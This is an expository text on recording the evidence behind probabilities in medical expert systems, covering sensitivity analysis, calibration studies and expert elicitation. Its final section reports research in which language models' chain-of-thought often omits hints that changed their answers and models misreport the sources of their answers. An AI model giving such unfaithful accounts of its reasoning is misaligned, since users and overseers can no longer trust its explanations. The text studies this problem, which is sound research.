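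Several other researchers tried similar combinations, mostly in the 1980s, although some of their papers have later online dates. Laskey and Lehner (1988), in *Belief Maintenance*, proposed an integrated approach to managing uncertainty that drew on assumption-based truth maintenance. Falkenhainer (2013), in *Towards a General-Purpose Belief Maintenance System*, described a program that manages probabilistic beliefs much as a truth maintenance system manages true and false ones. The program in *A Logical Interpretation of Dempster-Shafer Theory, with Application to Visual Recognition* (2013) computes belief functions from de Kleer's labels and assigns belief only to assumptions.

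Marvin Cohen (2013), not the Paul Cohen of the endorsements, came closest to looking for undocumented numbers. His Non-Monotonic Probabilist, designed for interpreting aerial photographs, treats probabilistic statements and rules as assumptions it may have to revise. It measures how far each one lacks supporting evidence and how much impact it has on the conclusion. The smaller of these two measures is the degree to which the conclusion relies on a "supposition". For example, a rule that is .5 unsupported and has an impact of .8 is a supposition to degree .5.

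Cohen's main example shows why a number's impact on the conclusion matters. Two analysts study the same object. One assigns .99 to a field and .01 to a forest, and the other assigns .99 to a building and .01 to a forest. If both are perfectly reliable, Dempster's rule yields certainty that the object is a forest. If the program discounts the first analyst by 1 percent and the second by 2 percent, the support becomes .66 for a field, .32 for a building and .01 for a forest. Hardly anyone would have evidence for those exact discounts, yet they change the best-supported answer from forest to field.

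The program looks for suppositions to revise only when lines of reasoning conflict, so it would not re-examine an undocumented number that nothing contradicts. It also measures support by how much belief a statement or rule leaves uncommitted. A consultant who assigns .6 to a disease and .4 to its absence leaves nothing uncommitted, so the program would treat her judgment as fully supported even if she recorded no evidence. It would need source labels to distinguish such a judgment from one with recorded evidence.

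### How one number changes a posterior

A user can't simply remove a prior from a Bayesian network, because the network needs a value to calculate with, but the user can ask what happens when that value changes. Strat and Lowrance used this kind of sensitivity analysis to choose what to explain about belief functions. In a Bayesian network, the effect of changing one number has a simple form.

The posterior probability of a disease is the probability of the disease and the evidence together, divided by the probability of the evidence. The network computes both as sums of products, and each product uses one entry from each node's table. A particular entry x can therefore appear only once in a product, so there is never an x². The other probabilities in the same distribution have to change with x so that they still add up to one, and the usual convention is to keep them in proportion. As *Making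 Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient* (2013) proves, the posterior is then a ratio of two linear functions:

f(x) = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

This is the sensitivity function of x. Its graph is a straight line or part of a hyperbola, according to *Evidence-invariant Sensitivity Bounds* (2012). At most three constants determine it, since dividing the numerator and denominator by the same number makes one of the four equal to 1. A program can find them with a few calculations instead of trying hundreds of values.

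Take a test that is positive for 90 percent of people with a disease and 10 percent of people without it. Both figures come from a good study, but nobody has recorded the evidence for the prior x. After a positive result, the probability of the disease is

f(x) = .9x / (.9x + .1(1 − x)) = .9x / (.8x + .1)

Suppose that treatment is worth its risks if this probability is at least .20.

| Prior | Probability after a positive test | Advice |
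|---|---|---|
| .01 | .08 | Don't treat |
| .05 | .32 | Treat |
| .20 | .69 | Treat |

Setting f(x) equal to .20 gives x = .027. The physician only needs to know whether the prior is above or below .027.

The slope of the function at the current value is a common measure of sensitivity. At a prior of .05 the slope is about 4.6, so raising the prior by .01 raises the posterior by a little under .05. Even when the slope is steep, the advice may not change. At a prior of .01, for example, the slope is 7.7, but raising the prior to .02 would still leave the patient untreated.

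Van der Gaag and Renooij therefore also calculate an admissible deviation, which is how far a number can move in each direction before the most likely outcome changes. They analysed the oesophagus network with data from 156 patients. The table shows one probability for each of four patients:

| Probability | Value | Slope of one function | Change that gives a different most likely stage |
|---|---|---|---|
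| A scan wrongly shows spread to the lungs | .05 | .71 | None |
| A scan wrongly shows local spread | .02 | 2.07 | A rise of .15 |
| A tumour of a certain shape and length has grown to depth T2 | .20 | .35 | A fall of .10 |
| A scan wrongly shows growth into the mediastinum, the space between the lungs | .05 | 1.34 | A fall of .002 |

The slope would be a poor guide here. The second probability has the steepest slope, but it would have to be more than eight times as large to change the stage. The third has the shallowest slope, but halving it would change the stage. The last probability is alarming because hardly any expert could justify choosing .05 over .048.

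### Marking only what could change the advice

If the numbers have source labels, a program can use dependency labels and sensitivity functions together to mark a conclusion only when an undocumented number could change the decision. Nobody designed either technique to find missing evidence.

In the hospital example, the dependency label shows that *Neisseria* has documented support of .78 without the consultant's rule. If the hospital treats when support reaches .75, the advice needs no mark, because the patient would be treated anyway. If it treats at .85, the advice depends on the undocumented rule, because support reaches .91 only with that rule.

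The program would use the sensitivity function for the undocumented prior. If physicians agree that the prior lies between .05 and .20, the posterior could range from .32 to .69, but the advice is to treat in every case. The program could leave the advice unmarked and still show the range to anyone who asked for more detail. If the prior could be as low as .01, the program needs to mark the advice, preferably with a short reason: "Treatment is advised only if the prior is above .027, and no evidence for the prior is on record."

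This is far more useful than a general warning, because the physician knows which number to ask about and what answer would change the conclusion. A rough count of the hospital's own patients might be enough to show that the prior is well above .027.

Many Bayesian networks could do this without dependency labels. If a number can't affect the result for a particular patient, its sensitivity function is flat, and the program can ignore it. *Sensitivity Analysis for Threshold Decision Making with Dynamic Networks* (2012) uses a procedure that finds the sensitivity functions of one output for all the network's numbers by passing information once inward and once outward through a tree built from the network. Dependency labels are more useful in rule-based systems, where a conclusion may have several separate lines of support and a user can reasonably ask what would remain without one of them.

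### What a check of single numbers misses

Errors in several undocumented numbers can together change the advice, even when no single error would. In the example with a prior of .05, suppose that the test's true-positive rate of .90 and false-positive rate of .10 are also undocumented. The advice would still be to treat if only the prior fell to .027, only the true-positive rate fell to .475, or only the false-positive rate rose to .19. But if the prior is .035, the true-positive rate is .80 and the false-positive rate is .15, the posterior falls to .16, and the patient should not be treated.

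*Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) has an example with two medical tests in which the slopes are only .015 and .060. A program that checked one number at a time would probably flag neither. *Sensitivity analysis, multilinearity and beyond* (2015) shows that when several numbers vary together, the posterior is a ratio of multilinear functions, which can contain products such as xy but not x².

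This form helps a little if the numbers come from separate distributions. As any one number increases with the others fixed, the posterior moves in only one direction, so its highest and lowest values occur when every number is at an end of its range. The program therefore only has to check combinations of endpoints, but there are eight of these for three undocumented numbers and more than a million for twenty. Checking them all also tends to produce a mark for nearly everyone, because it includes cases where twenty experts all made their largest possible mistake in the same direction.

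Doubtful structure is harder to handle than doubtful numbers. Suppose the prior is .01 and the patient has tested positive twice. If the test's errors are independent, the probability of disease is .45, well above the threshold. The advice would stay the same if a program varied the prior from .01 to .20, so the program would leave it unmarked. But if the patient has some harmless condition that always triggers the test, the second result adds no information, and the probability is still .08. Changing the prior would not reveal this mistake, because the mistake is a missing arrow in the network. The assumption that the errors are independent therefore needs its own source label, and the program should also run the calculation without it.

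The range of variation can also be arbitrary. In the example, whether the physician sees a mark depends on whether the lower end of the range is .05 or .01, and whoever picked the range may have had no evidence either. Admissible deviation partly solves this problem because it gives the value at which the advice changes, and the physician can then judge whether that value is plausible. The advice also depends on the treatment threshold. With a threshold of .35 instead of .20, the patient with a prior of .05 would go untreated, so a program that marks an undocumented prior should also record who chose the threshold and why.

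### How much a noisy network gets wrong

If most numbers hardly matter, these checks may not be worth the effort. In 1996, Malcolm Pradhan and colleagues tested whether the numbers matter by deliberately distorting the probabilities in networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases. *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 2013) summarises the experiment. It also dates from 1996, and 2013 is its online date.

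The researchers used three networks with 42, 146 and 245 nodes. They added random noise separately to three types of number: the priors, the "links" (how likely a disease is to cause a finding) and the "leaks" (how likely a finding is to appear without any of the diseases in the network). They made ten noisy copies for each combination of network, type of number and noise level. They then ran these copies and the three originals, 273 networks in total, on simulated patients.

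They added the noise to the base-10 logarithm of the odds, with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 3. Even a standard deviation of 1 is drastic. For example, a probability of .8 has odds of 4 to 1, and a shift of one standard deviation changes the odds to 40 to 1 or .4 to 1, so the probability becomes .98 or .29.

The researchers scored each network by the average probability it gave to the correct answer, whether that was the presence or absence of a disease. Without noise, and with all the findings available, the average was .978. Noise consistently lowered the scores, but surprisingly little for such large errors. Noise in the links lowered them most. They concluded that it is much more important to get the diseases, the findings and the relationships between them right than to measure the probabilities precisely.

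The paper gives two main explanations. With enough evidence, many posteriors are so close to 0 or 1 that noise hardly moves them. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel in the average score. To illustrate the cancelling, the paper uses patients who each have a 70 percent chance of a disease. System A gives everyone a probability of .7, while System B gives a random half of them 1 and the other half .4. Both systems average .58 (the paper adds it up as .56).

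This example also shows a flaw in the score. If treatment makes sense when the probability of disease is above .5, system A treats everyone, which is right for patients with a 70 percent chance of disease, while system B leaves half of them untreated for no reason. The researchers argue that if noise doesn't degrade the diagnosis, it shouldn't degrade the decision, but their example contradicts this when diagnosis is measured by an average score. They acknowledge that the score can reward noisy networks for disagreeing with noise-free ones.

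They also caution that networks used for prediction may be more sensitive than those used for diagnosis, and that networks that combine causes in other ways may behave differently. The experiment used random noise, but experts often err in the same direction. If MYCIN's experts used .8 for any strong association because .9 felt too binding, for example, their errors would not cancel. The researchers also generated the simulated patients from the full original network, so the experiment could not show what happens when that network's probabilities or arrows are wrong about real patients.

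Van der Gaag and Renooij later obtained results from the oesophagus network that contradict the suggestion that such networks are highly insensitive to their numbers, and concluded that sensitivity may vary between applications. Their method was also different. Pradhan's team averaged over many patients, while van der Gaag and Renooij looked for numbers that could change the result for a single patient. A network can do well on average and still give a particular patient advice that depends on one doubtful probability. For the patient in the last row of the table, a shift of .002 in one of 932 probabilities changed the most likely stage of the cancer, and possibly the treatment.

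## Testing and revising judgments that cite no evidence

Sensitivity analysis can show that a patient's treatment depends on an undocumented number, but not whether the number is wrong. Whether users can inspect a probability's basis is a separate question from whether it predicts well. Users cannot inspect the basis for the consultant's .60 for a rash in *Neisseria* meningitis, but that figure may still predict well.

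### A thousand judgments and 200 babies

David Spiegelhalter, who wanted programs to store each number with its source, ran a test of this kind with two doctors at the Hospital for Sick Children in Great Ormond Street, London. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull, 1989) describes the results. Each year other hospitals referred about 200 newborns with suspected congenital heart disease to Great Ormond Street. Treatment had to start before the journey, so a clinician at Great Ormond Street had to make a first diagnosis by telephone.

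As a step towards a belief network for this task, three paediatric cardiologists considered 27 diseases and 24 questions, such as whether the baby was grunting. For each disease, they agreed on a range for how often each possible answer would apply to newborns with that disease. They made 999 independent judgments in all. Nobody told them how to arrive at a range or exactly what it should mean, and the article lists no cases or studies behind the individual ranges.

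The researchers collected data on 200 babies only after the cardiologists had finished their estimates, so nobody could fit the estimates to the results.

| Disease | Finding | Cardiologists' range | Babies with the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoplastic left heart (an underdeveloped left side) | Grunting | 30–40% | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| Hypoplastic left heart | Heart failure is the main problem | 90–95% | 18 of 20 (90%) |
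| Aortic stenosis (a narrowed outlet from the heart) | Heart failure is the main problem | 90–95% | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Non-urgent heart disease | A murmur without symptoms is the main problem | 100% | 11 of 21 (52%) |

The estimates for hypoplastic left heart are extremely good, and the one for non-urgent heart disease is badly wrong. Four babies are too few to say much about aortic stenosis. In fairness to the cardiologists, they were estimating what a specialist would find at Great Ormond Street, while the data came from what other doctors reported over the telephone.

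### The Brier score and its two parts

To score all the judgments together, Spiegelhalter and colleagues took the midpoint of each range and used the Brier score, which meteorologists developed for weather forecasts:

B = ½ Σ (eᵢ − pᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i, and eᵢ is 1 for the answer that occurred and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. One baby with aortic stenosis had a murmur without symptoms. The cardiologists' midpoints, rescaled to add up to one, were .046 for this outcome and .954 for heart failure, so the score was .91.

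The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that experts minimize their expected penalty by stating the probabilities they believe. The average probability of the correct answer, which the experiment with noisy networks used, does not have this property. If 70 percent of patients have a disease, an expert who gives every patient a probability of 1 averages .70, while an expert who honestly gives .7 averages only .58. Under the Brier score, the honest expert does better, with a penalty of .21 rather than .30.

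An expert can get a high penalty because her judgments are wrong or because the disease varies a lot from baby to baby. The score therefore needs splitting into two parts:

B = ½ (1 − Σ pᵢ²) + (Σ pᵢ² − pᵣ)

where pᵣ is the probability of the answer that occurred. The first part measures lack of discrimination. It is the penalty an expert would expect if her probabilities were correct, and it is small when they are close to 0 or 1. The average of the second part measures lack of reliability, or poor calibration. A positive average means that the probabilities are too extreme, and a negative one that they are too cautious.

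Suppose an expert gives a finding a probability of .8. The first part of the score is .16. If 80 percent of patients have the finding, the average score is also .16 and the second part is zero. If only 60 percent have it, the average score is .28, and the second part is .12 because of poor reliability. An expert who had said .6 would have averaged .24, all of it from the first part.

Over 3,944 questions, the cardiologists' average score was .12, and the averages for single diseases ranged from .08 to .22. Their estimates for persistent foetal circulation, in which a newborn's blood continues to bypass the lungs, scored poorly on discrimination but well on reliability. The cardiologists knew that the condition varied and roughly how much. Their estimates of what a chest X-ray would show in the lungs were less reliable.

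Grouping the events by their stated probability also helps, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average. Of 297 events with a stated probability between 41 and 50 percent, 131 occurred, or 44 percent. The stated probabilities were close to the observed frequencies for most groups, with some tendency to be too extreme. The worst problem was with the 3,210 events that the cardiologists had given a probability of zero, because 74 of them occurred.

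Even an error rate of 2 percent matters when the stated probability is zero, because Bayes' theorem can never raise a zero, however strong the evidence. Spiegelhalter and colleagues suggested treating every zero as a range of 0 to 4 percent. This is sensible, but it is based on data from the same 200 babies, so it needs checking on others.

The study shows that experts can make good predictions without recording their evidence, but it had no comparison group of cardiologists who recorded theirs, so it can't show whether doing so would have made a difference. There were also only seven babies per disease on average, so the good overall result is weak evidence that any single number is accurate.

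Experts in other fields have done worse. According to *Using Belief Functions for Uncertainty Management and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Leaper and colleagues concluded in 1972 that programs for diagnosing abdominal pain should use survey data, since clinicians often have little idea of the true probabilities. The 2013 paper's own program, which identifies types of lesion, also did better with past data than with experts' opinions. Spiegelhalter and colleagues reply that Leaper's team compared only the final diagnoses and did not identify which estimates were wrong. They add that doctors have studied the signs of congenital heart disease more carefully than those of abdominal pain. If that explains the difference, experts' estimates are most reliable where someone could have documented them.

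### Turning a range into imaginary cases

The cardiologists gave ranges instead of single figures, and the width of a range shows how readily the estimate should change. Spiegelhalter and colleagues treat each range as the summary of an implicit sample, an imaginary set of past cases that would justify the same opinion. The program then adds real cases to the imaginary ones.

Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993), in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, represent an opinion about a yes-or-no finding by a beta distribution, a standard curve for an uncertain proportion. If the opinion has mean m and standard deviation s, it is worth

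n = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

cases. (The 1989 article uses a simpler formula without the −1.)

Say an expert estimates that 5 to 15 percent of babies with some disease have a fever. The mean is .10, but the standard deviation depends on whether we take the limits to be one or two standard deviations from the mean. A hospital then sees 20 babies with the disease, and 6 have a fever.

| | One standard deviation | Two standard deviations |
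|---|---|---|
| Value of s | .05 | .025 |
| Size of the implicit sample | 35 | 143 |
| Imaginary babies with a fever | 3.5 | 14.3 |
| New estimate | 9.5/55 = .17 | 20.3/163 = .12 |
| Share of the total that is opinion | 64% | 88% |

The estimate from the same words and the same 20 babies is .17 or .12, depending on a convention that the expert probably never heard of. In 1989 the researchers described their choice of one standard deviation as somewhat arbitrary. By 1993 they had tried other values and found that this one predicted well, so some evidence now supports the convention. Asking experts what they mean by a range, or how many cases they think their opinion is worth, would still be better.

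Data from real babies hardly change a good estimate. Under the 1989 formula, the range of 30 to 40 percent for grunting is equivalent to 91 cases, 32 of them with grunting. Adding the 19 real babies, 7 of whom grunted, changes the estimate from .352 to .355. Absolute certainty causes trouble here too. If the cardiologists assign 0 or 100 percent to every answer to a question, the implicit sample is infinite and no number of real babies can change the estimate.

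### When opinion becomes data

The source label for the fever estimate starts as "expert's opinion" and should presumably change to "case records" eventually. An obvious time to change it is when the real cases outnumber the imaginary ones. This takes just over 35 babies on the first reading of the range and just over 143 on the second. Great Ormond Street saw four babies with aortic stenosis in about a year, and at that rate even 35 would take almost nine years.

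Switching the label suddenly would also mislead readers. Just after the switch, opinion would still supply nearly half of the estimate, but a reader would see only "case records". The label could instead keep both counts, as in "opinion worth 35 cases, 3.5 with fever; hospital records of 20 cases, 6 with fever". The program can calculate the estimate from these counts, and a critic who distrusts the expert can ignore her opinion and use .30, the rate in the hospital records.

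The US Food and Drug Administration recommends something similar in its draft guidance from January 2026, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The agency recommends that drug companies document the information behind a prior and how many patients' worth of data the prior represents. It also suggests comparing that number with the total amount of information, including the trial itself. The guidance is not binding and concerns clinical trials, but the same ratio would suit a label in an expert system.

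Before combining an opinion with data, a program should check whether they agree. The expert had in mind babies with a fever rate of .10, and the rate in the hospital was .30, so a combined estimate of .17 may describe neither group. If her opinion were right, six or more fevers in 20 babies would occur only about 4 percent of the time on the first reading of her range, and 2 percent on the second. *Bayesian sample size determination for diagnostic accuracy studies* (2021) describes this kind of check, which compares the results with the prior's predictions. A surprising result could mean that the expert was wrong, that the hospital's patients are unusual, or that its nurses define fever differently, and averaging the numbers doesn't show which.

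The 1993 article shows how a program can run such checks continuously, using a network for six conditions that make newborns look blue and data from 168 cases. For each new baby, the program recorded a penalty based on the probability it had given to what happened, then compared the running total with the total expected if the expert was right. The clearest warning was about lung disease. The expert had estimated that 70 percent of babies with it would be sick, with a range of 50 to 90 percent, but only 6 of 16 were. Because her range was so wide, her estimate counted only as much as about four cases, and it fell to 44 percent after those 16 babies. In 3 of 21 such checks, a prior with no expert input would have predicted better.

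In *Empirical Evaluation of Prior Beliefs About Frequencies*, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (1994) formally tested judgments about congenital heart disease and again found them generally of high quality. They recommend monitoring and adjusting such judgments automatically.

A judgment can pass a check against data because it is too vague to be easily contradicted. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) demonstrates software for documenting and testing priors, using an invented cancer trial. Two experts expect response rates of about 30 and 42 percent, and their combined opinion has a mean of 36 percent and a standard deviation of 10.9 percentage points. In the trial, 18 of 40 patients respond, or 45 percent, and the software reports no evidence of conflict. By the same formula, a warning at the high end would have required 25 responses, or 63 percent. "Consistent with the data" therefore means little unless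 the label also shows how wide a range the opinion allowed.

An opinion can be given less weight when data contradict it. FDA describes methods that rely less on outside information the more it disagrees with the trial. One mixes the expert's prior with a prior that reflects no opinion. If we give each a weight of one half in the fever example, and read the range as one standard deviation, 6 fevers in 20 babies raise the estimate to .27 instead of .17. This is a sensible protection against a confident expert who is wrong, but someone has to choose the weights, and the label should identify who chose them.

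The network for blue babies improved with experience. When the program updated its numbers after each case, its most probable disease was correct for 110 of the 168 babies, compared with 99 when it kept the expert's original numbers. A simpler network that started without expert numbers and learned from the cases got 111 right, but it needed about 120 cases to perform almost as well as a version that had the expert's numbers. The expert's numbers were therefore useful mainly for the first hundred or so patients.

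### Whether a good record is enough

If a number keeps predicting well, asking where it came from may seem pointless. Few people ask a weather forecaster for reasons if it rains on 70 percent of the days when she forecasts a 70 percent chance of rain. In his comment in Clark and colleagues, Spiegelhalter argues that an expert system handles many similar cases, so people must judge it at least partly by how it performs over repeated use. He adds that probability allows systematic criticism and improvement as cases accumulate.

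This argument is good when the record concerns the number in question. If the hospital checks 500 patients with *Neisseria* meningitis and 300 have a rash, it no longer matters why the consultant said .60. But by then the hospital's count is documented evidence for the number, which should get a new label. The harder case is an untested number from an expert whose other numbers have proved accurate. Her record is a reason to prefer her estimate to a stranger's, but it does not replace a label, for several reasons.

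An expert's estimate of the probability of a rare event takes too long to test. To be 95 percent sure that a complication affects fewer than one patient in a thousand, a hospital needs about 3,000 patients without a case. A hospital that treats 200 newborns a year would need 15 years to see that many. Testing the estimate together with the expert's estimates for more common events gives quicker results, but an expert can do well on common events and still be wrong about the rare one.

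A record also applies only to the conditions in which it was collected. The cardiologists were thinking of examinations by specialists, and some of their numbers may have failed because the reports came by telephone. Anyone who knows the basis of a number can anticipate such a problem, but a hospital with only a record discovers it after enough babies have had wrong predictions.

Some judgments get no feedback. The network for blue babies has 20 variables, but the 168 cases generally supplied data on only 10 of them. The others, such as the blood flow through the lungs, lie between the disease and what a doctor can report over the telephone, so nobody could check the expert's estimates for them directly. Treatment can also hide outcomes. If doctors treat every baby that the program classifies as at risk, they never learn how many would have been fine without treatment.

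Finally, a physician is responsible for an individual baby. In the group with probabilities of 41 to 50 percent, 44 percent of events came true. That figure combines events involving grunting, heart rates and X-rays, and no parent would accept it as a reason for treating their child. The physician can compare listed evidence with her patient. The label on the laboratory's .82 showed that the samples included no babies under one year old, which a record of good predictions for older patients would not reveal.

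### Whether writing down reasons improves judgment

Making experts record their evidence might also make them more accurate. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested a similar idea in *Reasons for Confidence*. They suspected that people are overconfident because they look for evidence that supports their answer and disregard the rest. In their first experiment, people listed reasons for and against both possible answers to a question before choosing one and stating their confidence. This made their confidence match their accuracy more closely. In a second experiment, people chose an answer first and then gave reasons. Listing a reason against the answer improved this match, but listing only a reason for it did not.

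If a label has a single box marked "evidence", most experts will fill it with whatever supports their number. A second box for evidence against the number would take little extra time, but it may not always help. Lawyers who had to think of reasons why they might miss their goals in a case were no better calibrated than other lawyers.

More evidence doesn't necessarily help either. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a 1965 experiment in which Stuart Oskamp gave people a case study in four parts. They grew more confident with each part, but their accuracy did not increase significantly. By the end, more than 90 percent of them were overconfident. A long list of evidence on a label could likewise make the expert who writes it overconfident, and perhaps the physician who reads it.

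Researchers who study accountability test whether people judge better when they have to answer for their judgments. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for how they reached their forecasts (process accountability), how accurate the forecasts were (outcome accountability), both, or neither (the control group). The researchers found long-term benefits from outcome accountability. On their rescaled Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters under process accountability scored .098 worse than those under outcome accountability (standard error .021). Forecasters under both scored .037 worse than those under outcome accountability alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

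Process accountability resembles having to justify a probability in writing, so these results count against the idea that documentation alone makes experts more accurate. They suggest that experts should also compare their probabilities with what happened, as the monitors for blue babies would allow. But forecasters in a tournament learn outcomes that many doctors never see. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral thesis, reports that accountability generally did not improve judgments on politically charged or highly random tasks and sometimes made them worse, though some types helped in some settings.

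Structured elicitation uses formal procedures to question experts. In one of these, the roulette method, experts spread chips over possible values to show how likely they consider each one. Penn's software supports this method, records which expert supplied each prior, and combines the opinions of several experts. In the example, it weights two experts equally because of their similar seniority rather than their records of accuracy. The trial in the example is invented, so it cannot show whether the procedure improves estimates.

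The main reason to document a probability is therefore to let other people check it, not to make the expert more accurate. A hospital could test fairly cheaply whether documentation also improves accuracy. It could ask half of its cardiologists for ranges alone and the other half for ranges with reasons for and against, then compare the two groups' Brier scores on the next 200 babies.

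## Probabilities and explanations given by language models

A hospital without a cardiologist or a consultant to question might ask a language model how often patients with *Neisseria* meningitis have a rash. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It would answer in seconds and, if asked, add a probability, reasons and references. But it has no rules or table of probabilities that users can inspect. Its training adjusts billions of internal numbers, and no single one represents the frequency of a rash. Users therefore depend on what the model writes about its answer, which may not describe how it produced that answer.

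### Asking a model for a probability

The usual way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues asked 15 models for an answer from A to D and a number from 0 to 100, where 25 means a blind guess. The prompt printed in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead asks for one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", with no explanation.

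Researchers with access to a model's internals can also read the probability it assigns to each possible next word. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that this is a different signal from the confidence a model states, and that users mostly rely on the stated confidence. In earlier tests reviewed in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), models were systematically overconfident, results varied a lot with the prompt, and no way of asking for their confidence was always best.

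The lead researcher of ConfidenceBench wrote its 200 questions by hand and kept them private so that no model could have seen them in training. They cover spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic and the exact words at certain places in famous books. A quarter are about facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing blindly and always stating 25 percent would give a Brier score of .1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at .103. Five of the 15 models did worse than blind guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored .367. One human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored .105.

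The volunteer's score is more impressive than it looks, because the volunteer was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at telling good answers from doubtful ones. Gemini answered 82.7 percent of the questions correctly, so it would have scored about .14 by stating 83 percent every time. Varying its confidence cut that by a little over a quarter. The volunteer answered only 70.5 percent correctly and would have scored .21 by always stating 70.5 percent, but varying confidence cut that in half.

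On the unknowable questions, the stronger models tended to give a probability of 25 percent, even though their guesses were right much more often than that. The number seems to be a convention for "I don't know", much as .8 may have meant little more than "strong" to MYCIN's experts.

### Why calibration does not reveal the evidence

A model that is right 83 percent of the time and always states .83 is perfectly calibrated, even though that number isn't based on any evidence about the particular question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point about constant confidence in general. When a model's confidence does vary between questions, its calibration doesn't show whether the reasons it lists had anything to do with the variation.

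In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked for it or already has it by then. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internals are open to inspection. They recorded the model's internal activity at the line break just after an answer it was unsure of, and copied it to the same place after an answer it was sure of. The model then stated a lower confidence in the second answer, although the question and answer had not changed. Copying between two confident cases had much less effect.

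Kumaran and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence forms automatically as it finishes its answer, and reflects how well the answer fits the question. This is good evidence that models don't simply make up a number when asked. But an automatic evaluation leaves no list of evidence for a physician to check, so it resembles a consultant's "clinical experience". The main experiments also prevented the model from writing out any reasoning, so they are weaker evidence about models that reason before giving a number.

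This internal evaluation may be only loosely related to whether the answer is correct. The experiments in *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) replaced a model's wrong answer with the right one and, as a control, with other words. The parts of the model that produce stated confidence responded to whatever answer was present, but hardly to whether it was correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) similarly finds that the internal state behind a model's confidence is more closely related to whether the model will keep its answer than to whether the answer is right.

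If a model bases its probabilities on evidence, they should also change by the right amount when it receives new evidence. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models evidence over several turns of conversation and found that their beliefs only occasionally matched those given by Bayes' theorem. The larger models did better, and the largest had 70 billion parameters, so bigger systems may come closer.

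### Short and long accounts of an answer

MYCIN drew its explanations at every level of detail from one record of its reasoning. A language model can also explain a conclusion at several levels, with one sentence for a doctor in a hurry or ten pages for an engineer, but it writes each explanation as new text. Its summary may therefore not agree with its long version, and neither has to match what determined the answer.

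The best candidate for a trace is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many recent models write before they answer. Researchers often test it by asking a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint's influence.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was only 53.9 percent for hints that exploit a model's tendency to agree with people. Chen and colleagues, whose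 method Young followed, had found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

The rates depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the gap between 40 and 90 percent is too large to be explained by the choice of method.

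The level of detail also affects what the user learns. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword search of Young's data, in which 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. This method is crude, since a text can mention a hint in order to reject it. Still, most users read only the final answer, which usually left out the hint that had changed the result. The short explanation of kidney stones similarly omitted the weakest step.

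*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It adds that a mention proves little, because a model may reach its answer without the hint and only then compare the two. This is a reasonable objection to treating the rates of mention as a measure of honesty, since MYCIN's shorter explanations also left things out without being false. But users need to know when a hint changed the answer. If a physician types "I think it's *Neisseria*" and this tips the model towards *Neisseria*, the model's agreement is not independent support for the diagnosis.

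*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes another approach, which is to insert errors into a model's reasoning and measure their effect on what follows. If the answer stays the same despite an error in a supposedly essential step, that step probably didn't determine it. The paper's title indicates that the result depends on how difficult the task is.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research suggesting that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but that models can also keep writing long after they have settled on one. A physician should therefore trust a model's written steps in a long dose calculation more than the reasons it gives for its estimate of how often a rash occurs, because that estimate is closer to a remembered fact.

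### Telling documents from training

A source label for a language model's claim should at least distinguish between a document the model retrieved and something it learned in training. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) counts 126 studies that trace claims to outside documents but only 25 that trace them to a model's training.

A simple method is to ask the model which source it used. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) examined what determines the reply. The four models they tested read a one-sentence document, answered a question such as "What is the capital of France?", and then reported whether the answer came from the document or from their own knowledge. When the document said the capital was Tokyo, the models answered "Tokyo" and named the document as the source. When it was about snow, they answered "Paris" and named their own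 knowledge.

The researchers then removed the document, or replaced it with an irrelevant one, after the model had answered but before they asked about the answer's source. The model's report of the source never changed. At the same point in other trials, they took two conversations with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored internal state of the question and answer from one to the other. The report then followed the copied state every time, even though the document in the model's context stayed the same.

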